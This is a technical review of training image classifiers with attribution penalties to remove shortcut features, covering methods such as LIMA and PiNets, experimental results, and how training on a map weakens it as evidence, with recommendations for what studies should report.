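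Both scores were calculated with LIMA, the method used in training, and one of the loss terms rewards confidence when only the selected regions are visible. Greater confidence on damaged images can't be the whole explanation, since it would have raised the deletion score too. The network probably concentrated its evidence in fewer regions. But the training target is the network's own map of the original image, so if a watermark determined the original prediction, the target for the flipped image highlights the flipped watermark. The experiments don't include a test in which a known shortcut is changed.

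Accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual poses and settings, increased from 36.1% to 40.9%. A similar method that used gradient-based maps reached 39.1%, so training with less faithful maps produced more than half of the gain. The paper's results are best treated as provisional because it still contains drafting notes about a metric to verify and gives two figures, 37.0% and 24.5%, for the image area covered by what appear to be the same model's maps.

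Even a perfectly faithful attribution can highlight a shortcut. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) adapt models to tolerate having uninformative regions erased, which makes erasure-based attributions more accurate. They divide each image into a signal, which carries all the information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. If camels usually stand on sand, the sand is part of the signal because it helps predict the label.

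The best possible classifier, if suitably robust to erasure, provably has attributions that recover the signal. The proof assumes that the signal has no redundancy, which is usually false for shortcut data because the shortcut and the core feature both reveal the label.

Another option is to train the model so that its explanations are accurate, whichever features they highlight. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) describes a penalty on the error of a linear explanation in a neighbourhood of each training example. A model whose output is linear in the shortcut feature $s$, such as $f(s) = s$, would receive no penalty.

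This objective might work better alongside an explanation penalty. If the scores predict every change in a neighbourhood to within an error $e$, then changing the marked features by $v$ changes the output by at most

$$\lvert f(x+v) - f(x)\rvert \le \lvert \phi_S^{\top} v\rvert + e$$

where $\phi_S$ contains the scores of the marked features. An explanation penalty reduces the first term and the accuracy penalty is meant to reduce the second. The guarantee would still require a neighbourhood wide enough to include the removal of the patch, and a limit on the largest error instead of the average.

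### Attributions that produce the prediction

Lobet and Chiaromonte object to gradients because they are by-products of a network's computation, not steps in it. Their networks, called PiNets, calculate a coefficient $\pi_i(x)$ for every input feature and add up the products:

$$\hat y = a + \sum_i \pi_i(x)\, x_i$$

The prediction is the sum of the products and the constant $a$, so there is no separate explanation that could conflict with it. This is a serious answer to the claim that models with equal outputs can have different attributions, because changing the products without changing their sum now means changing how the network reaches its answer.

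But the coefficients themselves depend on the input, which leaves room for a shortcut. Let the core feature $c$ and the shortcut $s$ each be 1 or −1, and let the network use the coefficients $\pi_c = sc$ and $\pi_s = 0$. Its prediction is

$$\hat y = (sc)\,c + 0 \cdot s = s$$

The core feature receives all of the attribution, and a penalty on the shortcut's coefficient would be zero. Yet flipping the shortcut reverses the prediction, while flipping the core feature leaves it unchanged.

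Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that the coefficients may highlight different features from the ones they depend on. They test for this by multiplying each feature by its coefficient and running the result through the network again. The test exposes the dependence in the example because it changes the input. It sets the shortcut to 0, and the prediction drops to 0 as well.

Their own experiments also show that a built-in attribution can be meaningless. On artificial images of shapes, a PiNet with a simple final stage classified accurately, but its coefficients located the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. A final stage designed to preserve spatial structure located them much better.

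### Masks can help without the attribution

The most practical argument for training on attributions is that explanation penalties often reduce reliance on shortcut features, as they did on the decoy digits. If a method works, it may not matter that its attribution map is poor evidence of what the model relies on. However, the benefit could come from the masks, which researchers can use without calculating attributions.

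Chen and colleagues tested this alternative. They also use LIMA, but with object masks. If the highest-ranked region $v$ lies outside the object, they add to the loss

$$p(y \mid \text{only } v) + 1 - p(y \mid \text{everything except } v)$$

where $p(y \mid \cdot)$ is the probability of the correct class. Training lowers this sum by making the network less confident when it sees only the outside region, and more confident when that region is missing. A second term limits what lower-ranked outside regions add. Both terms depend on the outputs for altered images, so the method is closer to training against changes in the marked features than to a gradient penalty. A network could still lower the loss by becoming unsure about any image with most of its pixels hidden.

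Two control methods used the same masks only to alter the training images, either by blanking out the background or by pasting the object onto a different background. The table gives accuracy on unaltered photographs, averaged over the same three networks.

| Training | Saliency-Bench | ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.2% | 76.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 57.3% | 76.6% |
| Blanked backgrounds | 59.4% | 75.9% |
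| Swapped backgrounds | 59.8% | 74.9% |
| Attribution constraint | 59.8% | 77.5% |

Swapping backgrounds worked as well as the attribution constraint on Saliency-Bench, but the constraint did better on ImageNet-S, partly because both controls did worse there than ordinary fine-tuning. These accuracies are weak evidence of how much the models rely on backgrounds, because backgrounds in unaltered photographs keep any correlation they have with the label.

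The same team trained a model to tap the right button in phone screenshots. Rewarding successful taps raised the success rate from 84.6% to 87.7%, but lowered the share of attributions that hit the target button from 81.5% to 76.9%. The attribution constraint improved both, to 89.2% and 86.2%. These percentages are all consistent with a test set of 65 tasks, which would mean the constraint produced one more successful tap than the reward did. Chen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and do not claim statistical significance.

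Explanation constraints could also reduce the training data needed. In linear regression, the average excess error at the training inputs is $\sigma^2 D/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, $D$ the number of features and $n$ the number of examples. If people correctly mark 80 of 100 features as irrelevant, 200 examples give the same error as 1,000 would with all the features. The saving should be smaller in a neural network, where zero gradients at the training examples don't remove a feature completely. Needing less data is a good reason to use masks, but it doesn't make the resulting map better evidence of what the model relies on.

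### What a clean map is worth after training

An invented example shows how training on a map can weaken it as evidence. Let $r$ be the share of models that rely on the shortcut, $b$ the share of those models with a clean map, and $a$ the share of the other models with a clean map. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with a clean map relies on the shortcut is

$$P(\text{reliance} \mid \text{clean map}) = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + (1-r)\,a}$$

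Both rows of the table start from even odds, $r = 0.5$.

| Invented example | Clean maps among models that ignore the shortcut | Clean maps among models that rely on it | Chance of reliance after a clean map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not use the map | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Training rewarded clean maps | 99% | 80% | 45% |

If a model wasn't trained on its attribution map, a clean map, meaning one that doesn't highlight the shortcut, lowers the chance that the model relies on the shortcut from 50% to 10%. If the model was trained on the map, the same result barely changes the 50% starting chance. A map that still highlights the shortcut after this training remains informative, because it would occur in 20% of the models that rely on the shortcut and 1% of those that don't, which raises the chance of reliance to 95%.

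Training on attributions can make a clean map stronger or weaker evidence that a model ignores the shortcut. In the example, 90% of models that ignore the shortcut and 10% of those that rely on it have clean maps before such training. If training changed these shares to 99% and 5%, a clean map would be stronger evidence. But the first share can't rise above 100%, so a clean map becomes weaker evidence once the second exceeds about 11%. This is likely to happen if a network can satisfy the penalty by flattening its slopes at the training examples.

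The calculation also has to allow for penalties that work. Suppose training reduces the share of models that rely on the shortcut from 50% to 20%. A clean map then leaves a 17% chance of reliance instead of 45%, but almost all of that improvement comes from the method's record of reducing reliance, not from the map. For a clean map to leave a 10% chance again, the method would have to reduce that share to about 12%.

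Only tests that change the shortcut can establish such a record, and it may not carry over to a different kind of shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues, for example, found smaller gains with a colour cast than with coloured squares.

### Checking with an attribution that training did not use

A researcher can keep a second attribution method out of training and use it only for checking. Chen and colleagues did this with gradient-based maps and with RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records the effect on the output. On Saliency-Bench, the share of maps that hit the object rose in five of six combinations of network and method and fell slightly in the sixth. For ResNet-101, it rose from 40.3% to 46.0% with RISE and from 37.9% to 48.9% with gradient-based maps. For the other two networks, no change exceeded 4 percentage points.

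Jiao and colleagues also report Grad-ECLIP, a held-out method that uses gradients. The table gives the share of attribution that fell inside the object's box.

| Network | LIMA, baseline | LIMA, trained | Grad-ECLIP, baseline | Grad-ECLIP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.1% | 68.3% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 55.5% | 66.9% | 44.8% | 50.5% |

The gains were 13.2 and 11.4 points under LIMA, the trained attribution, compared with 1.0 and 5.7 points under Grad-ECLIP. A researcher who looked only at LIMA would have overestimated the improvement.

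Disagreement between two explanation methods can be hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so some disagreement is normal even when a model wasn't trained on either method. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same units (pixels or regions, for example) and treat missing features in the same way. Measuring the disagreement before training with an explanation penalty would also help, because it would show whether the gap grew afterwards.

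Agreement between two attribution methods is less reassuring if both miss the same failures. SmoothGrad with little noise would miss the same flattened function that a plain gradient misses. A map limited to the marked pixels cannot show that a network has switched to an unmarked copy of the shortcut.

Suppose we add a second map to the invented example. Among models with a clean first map, the second is also clean for 95% of those that ignore the shortcut and 30% of those that rely on it. A second clean map would then reduce the chance of reliance from 45% to 20%. If the methods share a blind spot and the second map is clean for 75% of the models that rely on the shortcut, the chance is still 39%.

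The best held-out attribution method responds to the relevant change, such as painting out the patch. Such a method is hardly different from an ablation test, which is easier to interpret.

### What a report should contain

The evidence in the table below supports the claim that the network no longer relies on the shortcut, which is different from the claim that the explanation penalty removed the shortcut.

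| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The shortcut, the masks and the exact change tested | Removing, adding and scrambling a feature can give different results |
| The same network's accuracy with the shortcut aligned, scrambled and absent | The drop when the shortcut is scrambled measures reliance |
| Accuracy by group, including examples where the shortcut suggests the wrong label | An average can hide the most dangerous errors |
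| A test that changes suspected copies together with the marked feature | Reliance may have moved to an unmarked feature |
| The accuracy of a reference network trained without the shortcut | A penalty can also damage the use of core features |
| Results from several training runs | One successful network may be luck |

To claim that the penalty caused a result, researchers also need to run the same tests on three comparison networks: one trained with the same weight decay but no penalty, one that uses the masks only to alter images, and one that uses random masks. They should report which output and attribution the penalty used, and whether they chose its strength on validation data with a scrambled shortcut.

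Akter and colleagues recommend separately measuring the property that training targets, agreement with the annotated regions, and what the model relies on. They also recommend reporting conflicting measures instead of combining them into one favourable conclusion. For an explanation penalty, this means reporting the penalised score, the overlap with the mask, and the ablation results side by side.

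Overlap scores should be reported with the share of the image that the maps cover, because a map can hit the object just by being large. In one comparison by Jiao and colleagues, the variant with the highest hit rate (92%) had maps that covered 81% of the image. Sarpong and Commey say researchers should also check whether a map changes when they randomise the network's weights or train it on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same cannot describe what the network has learned.

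Researchers who claim to have removed a shortcut should report an upper limit on how often it still affects the model's decisions. If changing the shortcut alters none of $n$ randomly chosen test decisions, the true rate of altered decisions is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because $(1 - 3/n)^n \approx 0.05$. For example, if pasting a calibration patch into 300 randomly chosen photographs of malignant lesions changed no diagnosis, the researchers could say that such patches alter at most about 1% of diagnoses in similar photographs. With 30 photographs, the limit would be about 10%.
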